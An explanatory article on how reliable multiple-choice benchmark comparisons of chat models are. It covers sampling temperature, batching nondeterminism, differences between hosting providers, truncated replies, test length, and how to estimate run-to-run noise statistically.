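# How reliable are benchmark comparisons between chat models when some multiple-choice tasks give unstable scores?

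## What does a multiple-choice score for a chat model measure, and what does "unstable across runs" mean?

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that researchers use to compare AI models. Many of the best-known benchmarks for language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are multiple-choice exams. The model picks one of a few options for each question, and its score is the percentage it gets right. Developers publish these scores when they release a model, and readers usually assume that the model with the higher score is better.

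Multiple choice is popular largely because free text is hard to mark. Two answers can express the same idea in different words, and the best automatic tools for recognising this are language models themselves, as Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) point out in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*. With multiple choice, a short program can mark an answer by comparing one letter with another. Even with mechanical marking, though, the same model can take the same test twice and get different scores, and on some tests the difference is as large as the gap between the models that people want to rank.

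### From a question to a score

*OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024), a proposed standard for running such tests, includes an example from ARC-Easy, a set of grade-school science questions. The question is what Earth's core mostly consists of, and the options are basalt, iron, magma and quartz. The dataset holds the question, the options and the answer key, B (iron).

A program called an evaluation harness turns this record into a prompt, the text that goes to the model. A base model has only learned to continue text, so it may follow a bare question with another question. The harness therefore typically ends the prompt with the word "Answer:" and checks which letter has the highest probability of coming next. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) tested GPT-3 this way. A chat model is a base model that its developer has trained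 further to answer in conversation. Evaluators commonly let it write a reply and look for the letter there. Sometimes they have to, because many commercial services don't reveal the probabilities.

*The Metanym Game* (2026), which gave twelve chat models a science test, illustrates the chat-model approach. Its prompt contains the question, four lettered options, and an instruction to finish with a line containing "Answer:" and one letter. This is a zero-shot prompt, meaning it contains no solved examples. A few-shot prompt includes some solved questions before the real one. Hendrycks and colleagues used up to five, drawn from the same five for every question in a subject.

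The model then writes its reply one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software selects one. A setting called temperature controls how random the selection is. At temperature 0 the software always takes the most probable token. Above 0 it draws at random, and improbable tokens come up more often as the temperature rises. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, uses a temperature of 0.6 for its own chat models and for their rivals. So on the Earth's core question, a model might write two sentences about planet formation and answer iron in one run, while in another run a different early word might lead it to answer magma.

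The harness then searches the reply for the chosen letter, a step called answer extraction. The question scores 1 if the letter is B, the correct answer, and 0 if it is any other letter. A reply with no readable letter usually scores 0 too, which can greatly lower a model's score. On the first pass in *The Metanym Game*, a length limit cut off replies from Gemini 3.1 Pro, leaving 103 of 198 without a readable answer, and the model scored 41%. After a second attempt at those 103 questions, it scored 81%.

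Finally, the harness averages the marks. When a test's subjects have different numbers of questions, the evaluator can average over all the questions or average the subject scores. Biderman and colleagues report that this choice changes scores on one widely used test by several percentage points.

A multiple-choice score is the share of questions on which a model reaches the right letter, given a particular prompt, settings and way of reading its replies. The score depends on these choices as well as on the model's knowledge of the subject. Gu and colleagues collected published results for Llama 3 8B on ARC-Challenge, the harder companion to ARC-Easy, and found scores of both 60.2 and 78.6. One source had shown the model the lettered options and the other had not.

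### MMLU, GPQA and BoolQ

The MMLU test, which Hendrycks and colleagues introduced in a 2020 paper, has 15,908 questions on 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. Students collected the questions from freely available sources such as practice exams. Evaluators score models on about 14,000 of them.

GPQA is much smaller and harder. Specialists in biology, physics and chemistry wrote its 448 questions so that a web search would not reveal the answers. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), experts who had or were working towards a PhD in the field got 65% right, while skilled people from outside it got 34% right with web access and an average of more than half an hour per question. Most evaluators prefer the hardest part, GPQA Diamond. Both expert checkers answered each of its 198 questions correctly, and most non-experts got it wrong.

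BoolQ asks yes/no questions about a short passage from Wikipedia. Clark, Lee and colleagues (2019) built it mostly from queries people typed into Google, such as whether a hurricane has ever hit the UK. It has about 16,000 questions, and evaluators commonly use the 3,270 in its validation set.

| Test | Questions scored | Options | Score from guessing | Worth of one question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
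| MMLU | 14,042 | 4 | 25% | 0.007 points |
| GPQA, full set | 448 | 4 | 25% | 0.22 points |
| GPQA Diamond | 198 | 4 | 25% | 0.51 points |
| BoolQ, validation set | 3,270 | 2 | 50% | 0.03 points |

The real bottom of the scale is chance level, the score a model would get by guessing. A model that scores 27% on MMLU has done barely better than that. On BoolQ the bottom is higher than the chance level in the table, because "yes" is the right answer more often than "no". Clark and colleagues found that a program that always answers "yes" gets about 62%, so 65% is a poor score.

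The last column is more relevant to stability. One changed answer moves a GPQA Diamond score by half a point, as *On-Policy Self-Training* (2026) also notes, while moving an MMLU score that far takes about 71 changed answers in the same direction. Suppose a model takes GPQA Diamond three times and gets 111, 114 and 117 questions right, for scores of 56.1, 57.6 and 59.1. Researchers summarise this scatter with the standard deviation, which is roughly the typical distance of a score from the average. Here it is 1.5 points, or three questions.

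### Four meanings of "unstable"

Part of the confusion about unstable benchmarks comes from the word "run", which can mean either testing a model once or training it. People also call scores unstable when they change after someone edits the prompt. These are different problems, and fixing one may not help with the others.

In the simplest sense, a score is unstable if repeating the identical test gives a different score. For *Jais 3* (2026), a report on Arabic-centred models, the developers ran each of their models three times on every benchmark, with the same prompts and settings but a different random seed (the number that starts the computer's sequence of random draws). Almost 90% of the results varied by less than a point between runs. This variation, called run-to-run noise, comes largely from the random draws that produce the reply, and an evaluator can reduce it by averaging several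 runs.

Psychologists have long had the same worry about tests for people, and they use the term "test-retest reliability" for how stable a score is when the same person retakes a test. Lin (2025), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, applies the idea to language models. The comparison is imperfect because a person may be tired the second time or remember the questions. A chat model in a fresh session does neither, so differences between its scores must come from random sampling, small numerical variations in the computation, or an unannounced update by the provider.

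A score may also be stable across repeated runs but move when the evaluator changes something that shouldn't matter, such as the order of the options or their labels. Psychologists call the agreement between two supposedly equivalent versions of a test parallel-forms reliability, and it can be very poor for language models. *From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2025) describes an experiment by Oh and Demberg on moral dilemmas, where relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)" reversed many of the models' preferences. More repeats won't reveal this problem, and neither will setting the temperature to 0, because the harness still uses only one wording. The evaluator has to try several wordings and see how far the score moves.

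*Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026) measured both kinds of reliability on the same models. The models chose between a sure number of game tokens and an even chance of winning 20. The researchers repeated every choice 50 times and estimated the sure amount at which each model would switch. For Claude Opus 5, the switching point had a standard deviation of 0.31 tokens over repeats, and it shifted by 0.95 tokens when the researchers reversed the order of the options. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the standard deviation was 0.03 tokens and reversing the order made no difference. The task has no right answers, so these figures can't be converted into exam scores, and a standard deviation is a different kind of quantity from a shift between two conditions. But repeating the choices in only one order, however many times, would not have revealed the shift in Opus 5.

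The other two complaints come from people who train models. During training, developers save copies of the model, called checkpoints, at intervals. Neighbouring checkpoints should be about equally good, yet their scores jump around. *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) found that ARC-Challenge scores varied over a range of 1.7 points across the last 30 checkpoints of small models with a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Each checkpoint is a slightly different model, so the scores would move even if every checkpoint gave perfectly repeatable answers. Averaging scores over checkpoints reduces the problem.

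Or a developer can train the whole model again with a different random seed. Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024) did this for *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, with ten models of seven billion parameters that differed only in the random numbers they started from. On COPA, a test with just 100 questions, the standard deviation between these siblings was 2.15 points. On MMLU it was 0.57, although the researchers marked MMLU by the most probable letter, with no random draws in the answers. (The siblings were all close to 25% on MMLU, so this was mostly a difference in how they guessed.)

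With chat models, the sources of variation can be mixed together. *On-Policy Self-Training* further trained Google's small Gemma 4 E2B model three times, each with a different seed, and reports standard deviations of 1.0 point on GPQA and 0.1 on MMLU when the model reasons before answering. If the replies were sampled randomly, those figures include some run-to-run noise as well as the effect of retraining. Testing each retrained model several times would separate the two.

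Retraining a model to measure how much its scores vary takes a lot of compute, so Heineman and colleagues looked for a substitute that takes less. They found that the scatter in scores over the last checkpoints of a single training run closely tracked the scatter from retraining. Across benchmarks, it explained 82% of the variation in retraining scatter when the runs differed in their starting weights, and 86% when they differed in the order of the training data. This helps researchers judge whether a new training method improves a model, but it is much weaker evidence about finished chat models, because the experiments used base models that were still in training. A benchmark that was noisy in those experiments may give stable scores when a finished chat model is tested on it twice, and the reverse could also happen.

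Someone who only wants to choose between two finished chat models can ignore the questions about training. They need to know whether the scores would hold up on a second run or under another reasonable prompt. The choice can still be difficult. For example, a comparison might rest on eight multiple-choice tests, with gaps of a point or two on most of them. On six tests, both models' scores barely change between runs, but on the other two, the lead switches from one run to the next.

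*Olmo 3* reports an average standard deviation of 0.22 points on MMLU and 1.48 on GPQA across 14 models, each evaluated three times. In the same paper, version 3.1 of the largest reasoning model leads version 3.0 by 1.0 point on MMLU (86.4 to 85.4) and trails it by 1.4 points on GPQA (56.7 to 58.1). The older version's lead on GPQA is larger, but it is about the size of the ordinary variation between runs on that test, while the newer version's lead on MMLU is more than four times the variation there. An evaluator with two tests as unstable as GPQA among eight could drop them, run them many more times, or keep them and give their margins less weight, and the choice may determine which model comes out ahead.

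## Why does the same chat model get a different score when the same test is repeated?

### Random sampling

The most familiar cause is that the model samples tokens randomly when the temperature is above 0. The effect on the score depends on how many questions the model might answer differently on another run and how many questions the test has.

Suppose the model answers question i correctly with probability pᵢ. Its mark on that question is 1 with probability pᵢ and 0 otherwise, and the variance of such a mark (the square of its standard deviation) is pᵢ(1 − pᵢ). This is zero for a question the model always gets right or always gets wrong. It reaches its maximum, 0.25, for a question the model gets right half the time. If the questions vary independently, their variances add up. The score is the sum of N marks divided by N, so its variance is the mean of these values divided by N, which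 gives:

run-to-run standard deviation = √( mean of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) ÷ N )

If a model always got the same mark on 60% of the questions and had an even chance of getting each of the others right, the variance of its marks would average 0.1 per question. On the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond, the standard deviation of its score would then be √(0.1 ÷ 198), or 2.2 percentage points. On the 14,042 questions of MMLU, it would be only 0.27 points, because a longer test averages out more of the random variation. Averaging four runs of the same test would halve either figure.

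A model's individual answers can vary much more between runs than its total score. In *Small Models Exhibit Limited Answer Consistency in Repetition Trials*, Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2026) asked 26 open models the same questions ten times at each of three temperatures (0.3, 0.7 and 1.0). The questions came from MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of MMLU, and MedQA, which has 1,273 five-option questions from the US medical licensing exam. They counted an answer as consistent if the model chose the same option at least nine times out of ten. Small models, with 2 to 8 billion parameters, typically answered 50% to 85% of the questions consistently. The three medium-sized models, with 50 to 80 billion parameters, exceeded 95% at their best temperatures.

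Llama 3 8B Instruct was consistent on 79% of the MMLU-Redux questions at temperature 0.3 and on only 50% at 1.0. Even at 1.0, its score had a standard deviation of just 0.3 points, because answers that changed from right to wrong were nearly balanced by answers that changed the other way. The MedQA results also fit the formula. It allows a standard deviation of at most 1.4 points on a test of that length, and the measured values run from 0.2 to 1.5. (An estimate from ten runs is itself rough.)

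Mixtral 8x7B was consistent on 98% or 99% of the MMLU-Redux questions, yet its score had a standard deviation of 9 to 10 points. Independent draws can't produce both figures, and Pinhanez and colleagues don't explain the discrepancy. Perhaps a fault affected many questions at once in some of the runs, in which case the formula would not apply, because the questions would no longer vary independently. Or the table may contain a mistake, since its rows for two IBM models of different sizes are identical to the last digit.

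### Temperature zero

Setting the temperature to 0 does not always make scores repeatable. In *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024) tested five chat models (GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, two sizes of Llama 3, and Mixtral 8x7B) at temperature 0 with a fixed random seed. They used eight multiple-choice tasks of 100 to 282 questions each, four from MMLU and four from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. They ran each model on each task ten times with solved examples in the prompt and ten times without. On some tasks, the best and worst of the ten runs differed by 5 to 15 points.

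These swings are so large partly because the tasks are short. Under the formula, the standard deviation is largest when a model has a 50% chance of answering each question correctly. It is then 5 points on a 100-question task but only 0.4 points on all of MMLU. The highest and lowest scores in ten runs are typically about three standard deviations apart.

The paper also reports a gap of up to 70 points between the best and worst possible performance, but Atil and colleagues calculate both from all ten runs combined, so the gap is not a swing in the score from one run to another. They count a question towards the best possible accuracy if the model got it right in any run, and towards the worst only if the model got it right in all ten. With solved examples in the prompt, Mixtral's best possible accuracy on college mathematics was 75% and its worst was 3%, while its median run scored 31.5%.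 The model therefore got 72 of the 100 questions right in some runs and wrong in others, but its actual scores were much closer together.

Two further measures separate changes of wording from changes of answer. TARr, the total agreement rate for raw output, is the share of questions on which every run produced exactly the same text. TARa is the share on which every run gave the same answer once it was extracted from the text. On a task about whether a path ends where it started, GPT-4o had a TARr of 46% and a TARa of 99.6%, so nearly all the variation was rewording that left the answer unchanged. On college mathematics, its TARr was 0% and its TARa was 50%. Both figures come from the runs with solved examples.

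Atil and colleagues also ran GPT-4o and the larger Llama 20 times on college mathematics and found that the scores did not follow a bell curve. If the answers to the 100 questions varied independently, the scores should roughly follow one. Twenty runs is a small sample for judging the shape of a distribution, but the result suggests that the answers to some questions changed together, in which case the formula would understate the noise.

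### Where the differences come from

When Atil and colleagues ran the smaller Llama on their own computers, without the usual speed optimizations, its results were the same every time. This suggested that the variation came from how companies host the models. In the published version of their paper, *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM System Settings in Hosted Environments* (2025), they speculate that it has to do with how providers group different users' requests together. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), from the AI company Thinking Machines, explains the mechanism in detail.

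Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of addition can affect the result. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,230, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,230 + 4, it rounds 1,234 down to 1,230, and adding the second 4 gives 1,230 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,238 and rounds up to 1,240. Language models perform a huge number of additions for each token and commonly store numbers in a 16-bit format called BF16, which keeps only two or three significant digits.

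To save time, a server processes several users' requests together as a batch. The software chooses how to divide up the additions partly by the size of the batch, which depends on how busy the service is. So the same question can produce slightly different probabilities at busy and quiet times. Thinking Machines argues that the unpredictable order in which processor cores finish their work, a popular explanation for the differences, has no effect when a language model generates text. To illustrate this, the company repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics chip and got the same result to the last bit.

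*How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty, 2026) confirmed this with a small Qwen model. The most probable token never changed when the same text was run twice on its own, but running it in a batch of 32 changed that token at 62 of 32,640 steps. All of these were near-ties, where the leading token was at most about 5% more probable than the runner-up. Larger models show the same pattern. *MarginGate* (Chu, Zhou and Zhang, 2026) found that batching changed between 0.3% and 1.3% of tokens in five models working on mathematics and coding problems.

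Those rates are low, but a reply has many tokens. If each token has a 0.5% chance of changing, about 63% of 200-token replies will contain at least one change, and all the text after it may differ. Thinking Machines asked a large Qwen model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different replies. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". When the company replaced the standard routines with ones that add in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 replies were identical. The replacement routines are slower. In a separate test, generating 1,000 short texts took 42 seconds with them instead of 26.

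This problem affects a multiple-choice test less if the model answers with a single letter, because a near-tie can then occur at only one step. If the model reasons first, a near-tie can occur at any of the hundreds or thousands of steps before the letter. Atil and colleagues found that answers were less consistent where replies were longer.

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, found the largest effects in reasoning models, which are trained to write out long working before they answer. The models always chose the most probable token, but the researchers varied the type of graphics chip, the number of chips and the batch size, for 12 combinations. On AIME 2024, a mathematics contest with 30 problems, a small DeepSeek reasoning model's accuracy had a standard deviation of 9.2 points in BF16 and zero in FP32, a 32-bit format with many more digits. On a set of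 500 mathematics problems, the BF16 figure was only 1.0 point. Much of the difference between the two tests is again due to the number of questions, because 9 points is about the most the formula allows for 30 questions. These tests aren't multiple choice, but models often reason at length on GPQA Diamond too.

Evaluators can't set the temperature to 0 for many current models. *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI That De-identification Systems and Their Gold Standards* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 rejected the setting as "deprecated" when called through Amazon's cloud service. According to *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), OpenAI's own service returns an error if a request to a reasoning model includes a temperature, but the same request succeeds through OpenRouter, which forwards requests to many providers. DeepSeek's documentation for its reasoning model says that the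 setting has no effect and triggers no error. An evaluator could therefore unknowingly report results "at temperature 0" from a model that was sampling at random.

### Would a truly repeatable score be more accurate?

If the provider has solved the numerical problem and accepts a temperature of 0, every run will give the same score, but that score may be no closer to the model's real ability. Miller (2024) illustrates this in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* with an imaginary true/false test in which the model answers each question with one token.

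At temperature 1, the model's probability of being right varies evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. Its score is uncertain for two reasons. It may answer the same questions differently next time, which contributes an average variance of 1/6 per question. A different set of equally good questions might also be easier or harder for it, which contributes 1/12, for a total of 1/4. Averaging over repeated runs shrinks the first part towards zero but leaves the second, so the minimum variance per question is 1/12.

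At temperature 0, the model always gives the more probable answer, so it gets a question right every time if the correct answer's probability was above one half, and wrong every time if it was below. This removes the run-to-run noise. But each question's score is now fixed at 0 or 1, which raises the variance between questions to 1/4, three times the previous minimum, and further runs can't reduce it.

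On a test of 198 questions, these variances would give the following standard errors (the typical size of the chance error in a score):

| Number of runs | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6 points | 3.6 points |
| 4 | 2.5 points | 3.6 points |
| Very many | 2.1 points | 3.6 points |

In this example, setting the temperature to 0 prevents a second run from revealing the noise, but it doesn't make the score from a single run any more reliable.

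Lowering the temperature can also change a model's expected score. In Miller's second example, the probability of a correct answer varies evenly from 1/3 to 1 across questions, and the expected score is 67% at temperature 1 and 75% at temperature 0. Both examples are deliberately simple, and temperature has a less predictable effect when a model reasons before answering. In practice, the shift can be large. In experiments by Pinhanez and colleagues, the base version of Llama 3 8B scored 59.0% on MMLU-Redux at temperature 0.3 and 42.8% at 1.0.

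Temperature 0 still makes sense for someone who plans to use the model at that setting. It also helps an engineer check whether a software change has altered a model's answers. To reduce noise in a comparison, Miller recommends leaving the temperature alone and averaging several answers to each question. When the model answers directly, evaluators can instead use the probability it assigns to the correct option, which removes the random draw. Yuan and colleagues also favour random sampling with several runs if the evaluator has enough computing power, and recommend FP32 for anyone who relies on a single run at temperature 0.

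### Different hosts for the same model

Many companies sell access to the same open model, but they don't all run it in the same way. *Forty Questions* (2026), an audit of hosts available through OpenRouter, notes that they declare different numerical precisions, some as low as 4 bits, and that some hosts declare none. OpenRouter can send a request to any of several hosts, so an evaluator who doesn't specify a host may repeat a test on a slightly different system without knowing it.

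Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks independently, tested several open models on GPQA Diamond through different hosting providers, keeping everything else constant and averaging four runs for each. Every model's score varied by provider, and GLM-4.6, which was new at the time, varied most. According to The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*, Epoch AI's chart shows GLM-4.6 ranging from around 80% to below 40% across 15 providers.

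The 40-point gap is too large to come from random sampling. With four runs of 198 questions and the earlier mean of 0.1, the standard deviation would be about 1.1 points. The gap doesn't show that some hosts ran a much less capable version of the model either, because Epoch AI found many failed requests. It retried each one up to three times and then marked the question wrong. Some hosts refused requests because too many had arrived in a short time, while others returned empty replies or cut replies off before the agreed limit. The experiment is good evidence that the choice of host can ruin a measurement, but weaker evidence about how much hosts differ when they return complete answers.

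*Ventor-QTest* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) measured how far the outputs of seven hosted versions of DeepSeek models departed from those of a trusted reference. The size of the departure had little detectable relationship with accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test, but larger departures coincided with lower success on Terminal-Bench, which sets long computer tasks. With only seven versions, the study could easily have missed a modest effect on multiple-choice scores.

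### Missing answers

Unlike other random variation, which can raise or lower a score, truncated and empty replies lower it, because a reply that stops before the final letter normally scores 0. If a run of GPQA Diamond loses ten replies from a model that would have got 80% of them right, its score falls by 4 points, nearly twice the standard deviation from sampling in the earlier example.

Length limits cause many of these losses, as they did for Gemini 3.1 Pro in *The Metanym Game*. Epoch AI found that OpenAI's open model gpt-oss 120B needs a limit of more than 32,000 tokens for a proper test on GPQA Diamond, and some providers allow less. The limits probably affect hard questions most, because models tend to write the most on them. The losses can also change from run to run, since a model's reply to the same question could fit within the limit once and exceed it the next time. In the experiments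 by Yuan and colleagues, the length of the DeepSeek model's reply to the same AIME problem had an average standard deviation of about 9,000 tokens across the 12 hardware set-ups.

If answers go missing in every run, averaging more runs won't correct the score. The evaluator has to count the missing answers and find out why. For its public results, Epoch AI reruns failed requests until no errors remain, except in extreme cases. This is reasonable when a server was overloaded, but harder to justify when the model repeated the same passage until it ran out of space, because an ordinary user would have received no answer either.

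## Which multiple-choice tests are unstable, and how many runs does it take to tell?

Random sampling, batching and lost replies can affect any test, but some tests are much noisier than others. *Olmo 3* measured this noise across a suite of benchmarks by running 14 models, including some from other developers, three times each. For each benchmark, the paper calculated the standard deviation of each model's three scores and averaged the 14 figures. It then sorted the benchmarks into three bands.

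| Benchmark | Task | Average standard deviation (points) | Band |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | Multiple choice | 1.48 | High variance |
| AlpacaEval | Open-ended replies | 1.24 | High variance |
| IFEval | Following exact instructions | 0.88 | High variance |
| ZebraLogic | Logic puzzles | 0.56 | Stable |
| Omega | Mathematics | 0.56 | Stable |
| AIME 2024 | Mathematics | 0.54 | Stable |
| HumanEval+ | Programming | 0.46 | Stable |
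| AGIEval | Multiple choice | 0.43 | Stable |
| BIG-Bench Hard | Mixed reasoning tasks | 0.39 | Stable |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming | 0.29 | Very stable |
| MBPP+ | Programming | 0.27 | Very stable |
| MATH | Mathematics | 0.25 | Very stable |
| MMLU | Multiple choice | 0.22 | Very stable |
| PopQA | Short factual answers | 0.16 | Very stable |

Only GPQA, AGIEval (questions from exams written for people) and MMLU are ordinary multiple-choice tests. Some BIG-Bench Hard tasks are multiple choice and others are not. *Olmo 3* also labels PopQA as multiple choice, but the harness scores it by checking whether the reply contains the known answer.

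The bands partly reflect how many times the models attempted each question. Each AIME score averages 32 attempts at every problem. If the attempts are independent, a score from one attempt per problem would be √32, or 5.7, times as noisy, at about 3.1 points. That is twice the figure for GPQA, so AIME is in the "stable" band only because of the averaging. The programming scores average ten attempts per problem. On the three multiple-choice tests, the models answered each question once per run.

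### How much does length explain?

GPQA has 448 questions and MMLU has 14,042, and under the formula a shorter test is noisier. If a model were equally uncertain about the average question on both tests, GPQA would be √(14,042 ÷ 448), or 5.6, times as noisy as MMLU. GPQA Diamond, which has 198 questions, would be 8.4 times as noisy. The tables in *Olmo 3* list the benchmark only as "GPQA", which could mean either set. The measured ratio of 6.7 lies between the two predictions, so length can explain nearly all of the difference.

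*RISE-RL* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested two small Qwen3 models, each as released and after five different kinds of further training, making 12 versions in all. It ran every version three times on eight benchmarks, and GPQA Diamond had the largest standard deviation of the eight for every version. *Jais 3* (2026) did the same for its six models on a range of Arabic tests. The least stable was a 100-question test of reading long documents, with an average standard deviation of 3.1 points.

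| Test | Questions | Models | Average standard deviation (points) | Lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 198 | 12 versions of Qwen3 | 2.11 | 1.09 to 2.92 |
| MedQA | 1,273 | 12 versions of Qwen3 | 0.56 | 0.12 to 1.12 |
| AraDiCE-Culture | 180 | 6 Jais 3 models | 1.28 | 0.56 to 2.56 |
| Arabic Cuisine | 1,597 | 6 Jais 3 models | 0.58 | 0.33 to 1.11 |
| FannOrFlop (poetry) | 6,984 | 6 Jais 3 models | 0.31 | 0.16 to 0.46 |
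| ArabicMMLU | 14,455 | 6 Jais 3 models | 0.17 | 0.03 to 0.24 |

On the Arabic tests, the noise falls with length roughly as the formula predicts. ArabicMMLU has about 80 times as many questions as AraDiCE-Culture, so it should be about 9 times as stable, and the measured factor is 7.5. (The question counts are slightly too high, because the developers removed some faulty questions before scoring.)

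The GPQA figure from Hou and colleagues is 1.4 times the one in *Olmo 3*. If *Olmo 3* used the full set of 448 questions, we would expect a factor of 1.5 from the difference in test length alone. But the two studies also tested different models, so the similarity between these factors is only weak evidence about which set *Olmo 3* used.

Based on length alone, GPQA Diamond should have been 2.5 times as noisy as MedQA in the Qwen3 experiments, but it was 3.7 times as noisy, probably because it was harder for the models. They scored between 37% and 60% on GPQA Diamond and between 60% and 82% on MedQA, and a question adds the most noise when the model gets it right about half the time.

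Scores varied more on *PHREEQC-MCQ-200* (2026), a test of 200 multiple-choice questions that models answer with the help of scientific simulation software. The test is slightly longer than AraDiCE-Culture, yet GPT-5.1's scores had a standard deviation of 4.1 points, about three times the average for the Jais 3 models on the Arabic test. GPT-5.1 switched between right and wrong on 118 of the 200 questions over four runs.

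How much scores vary between runs also depends on the model. *Comparing Large Language Models on Scrum Certification-Style Questions* (2026) reports five runs of several models on questions about Scrum, a method of managing software projects. The standard deviation was 0.10 points for Gemini 3 Flash with a zero-shot prompt and 0.58 for GPT-5 mini with a prompt that included source material. The models ranked in the same order in all five runs. A published noise figure for a test is therefore only a rough guide to how much a different model's scores will vary on it.

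A longer test may not make scores much more stable when each repetition involves retraining the model, as in *On-Policy Self-Training*. When the retrained Gemma models answered without reasoning first, the standard deviation was 0.8 points on MMLU, close to the 1.0 on GPQA Diamond. The harness marked those answers by comparing the probabilities of the options, so none of this variation came from randomly sampling replies. Retraining can make a model better or worse at many questions at once, and a long test doesn't average out that change. With reasoning, the standard deviation on MMLU was much lower, but three retrained models are too few to tell whether reasoning caused the drop.

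### Which questions change?

Two tests can have the same standard deviation for different reasons. One may have a few questions that the model answers almost at random, while the other has many questions on which it occasionally makes a mistake. An evaluator has to ask each question many times to tell these cases apart.

Alam (2026), in *What the Window Does Not Contain*, asked each of 12 model configurations every question 20 times at a temperature of 0.7. Alam called a question unstable for a model if the model's 20 answers were not all the same. The questions are about venture-financing documents and the answers are mostly numbers, dates or set terms, so the results don't carry over directly to multiple-choice exams.

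Between 6 and 29 of about 427 questions (1% to 7%) were unstable for the ten larger models, compared with 132 and 162 (31% and 38%) for two versions of a one-billion-parameter Gemma model. The larger models got at least 94% of the questions right and the small ones about 65%, so most of this difference may again come from how hard the questions were for each model. In only 1.9% of all model-question pairs was the model right between 30% and 70% of the time. In nearly all the other pairs, it was almost always right or almost always wrong.

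Faulty questions may be a further source of instability. Alam set aside 36 questions because the quotation recorded in support of the official answer was missing from the excerpt shown to the model or from the source document. For 17 of them, the excerpt lacked the evidence, and the models' answers were unstable in 33.8% of cases, compared with 8.7% for the sound questions. For another 17, the excerpt held all the numbers needed but the model had to calculate the answer, and the rate was 18.6%. For the last two, the excerpt was sufficient, but Alam could not trace the official answer to a document. When Alam recut ten of the deficient excerpts to include the evidence, the rate fell by only 5.8 percentage points, which could easily have been chance. The 36 questions were also harder than the rest and mostly numerical, which may instead be why the answers changed.

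The number of questions found to be unstable also depends on the number of runs. If a model gives a different answer to a question 5% of the time, there is a 64% chance of seeing a different answer at least once in 20 runs, but only a 14% chance in three runs. Counts from studies with different numbers of runs are therefore not comparable.

### What can three runs show?

Most of the standard deviations above come from only three runs per model. If the scores follow a bell curve with a true standard deviation σ, and n runs give an estimate s, then (n − 1)s² ÷ σ² follows a chi-squared distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. For three runs, 95% of that distribution lies between 0.051 and 7.38. The 95% range for σ is therefore from 0.52 times the estimate (√(2 ÷ 7.38)) to 6.3 times the estimate (√(2 ÷ 0.051)).

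| Runs | 95% range for the true standard deviation, as a multiple of the estimate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.52 to 6.3 |
| 5 | 0.60 to 2.9 |
| 10 | 0.69 to 1.8 |
| 20 | 0.76 to 1.5 |
| 30 | 0.80 to 1.3 |

The three GPQA Diamond scores of 56.1, 57.6 and 59.1 have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, but the range for the true standard deviation is 0.8 to 9.4 points. If the questions vary independently, it can be at most 3.6 points on a test of 198 questions. The remaining range of 0.8 to 3.6 is still too wide to show whether this model is unusually stable or unusually erratic.

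Some researchers use five runs, as Ramos, Alves and Martins (2026) did in *A Recipe for Long-Context Reasoning in Large Language Models* for tests that included GPQA Diamond. Averaging five runs makes the score more reliable and more than halves the upper end of the noise range, but the remaining uncertainty is large.

On AraDiCE-Culture, the 3.7-billion-parameter Jais 3 model scored 78.8% with a standard deviation of 0.56, and the 7-billion-parameter model scored 81.0% with a standard deviation of 2.56. The second standard deviation is more than four times the first, but three-run standard deviations from two equally noisy models differ by at least that factor about 9% of the time. Six models make 15 pairs, so one difference this large is unsurprising.

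Averaging over the 14 models in *Olmo 3* would narrow the 95% range to between about 0.8 and 1.35 times the estimate, if all the models were equally noisy on a given test. The averages are good evidence that GPQA is noisier than MMLU for models of that kind. They are much weaker evidence about any single model, or about the order of tests with similar figures, such as AGIEval (0.43) and BIG-Bench Hard (0.39).

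### Using the marks on individual questions

An evaluator who runs a 198-question test three times has 594 individual question scores, but usually calculates the standard deviation from only the three total scores. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, which is mainly about comparing pairs of models, Wang (2025) recommends using the individual question scores instead.

For each question, the evaluator calculates the variance of its marks across the K runs, with K − 1 as the divisor. The evaluator then averages these variances over all N questions, divides by N, and takes the square root. This is the earlier formula, with pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) replaced by an estimate from the marks.

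With three runs the calculation becomes very simple. A question that gets the same mark every time contributes zero. A question whose mark changes contributes exactly one third, whether the model got it right once or twice. If m questions changed:

run-to-run standard deviation = √(m ÷ 3) ÷ N

If 60 of the 198 questions in GPQA Diamond changed, the standard deviation would be √20 ÷ 198, or 2.3 points.

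Wang compared the two methods in a simulation with 100 questions and five runs, where every mark was a fair coin toss. Over 10,000 repetitions, both methods gave the right variance on average. But the estimates based on the five totals had about 500 times the variance of those based on individual marks. In this example, an estimate from the totals is typically off by about 70% of the true variance, and one from the individual marks by about 3%.

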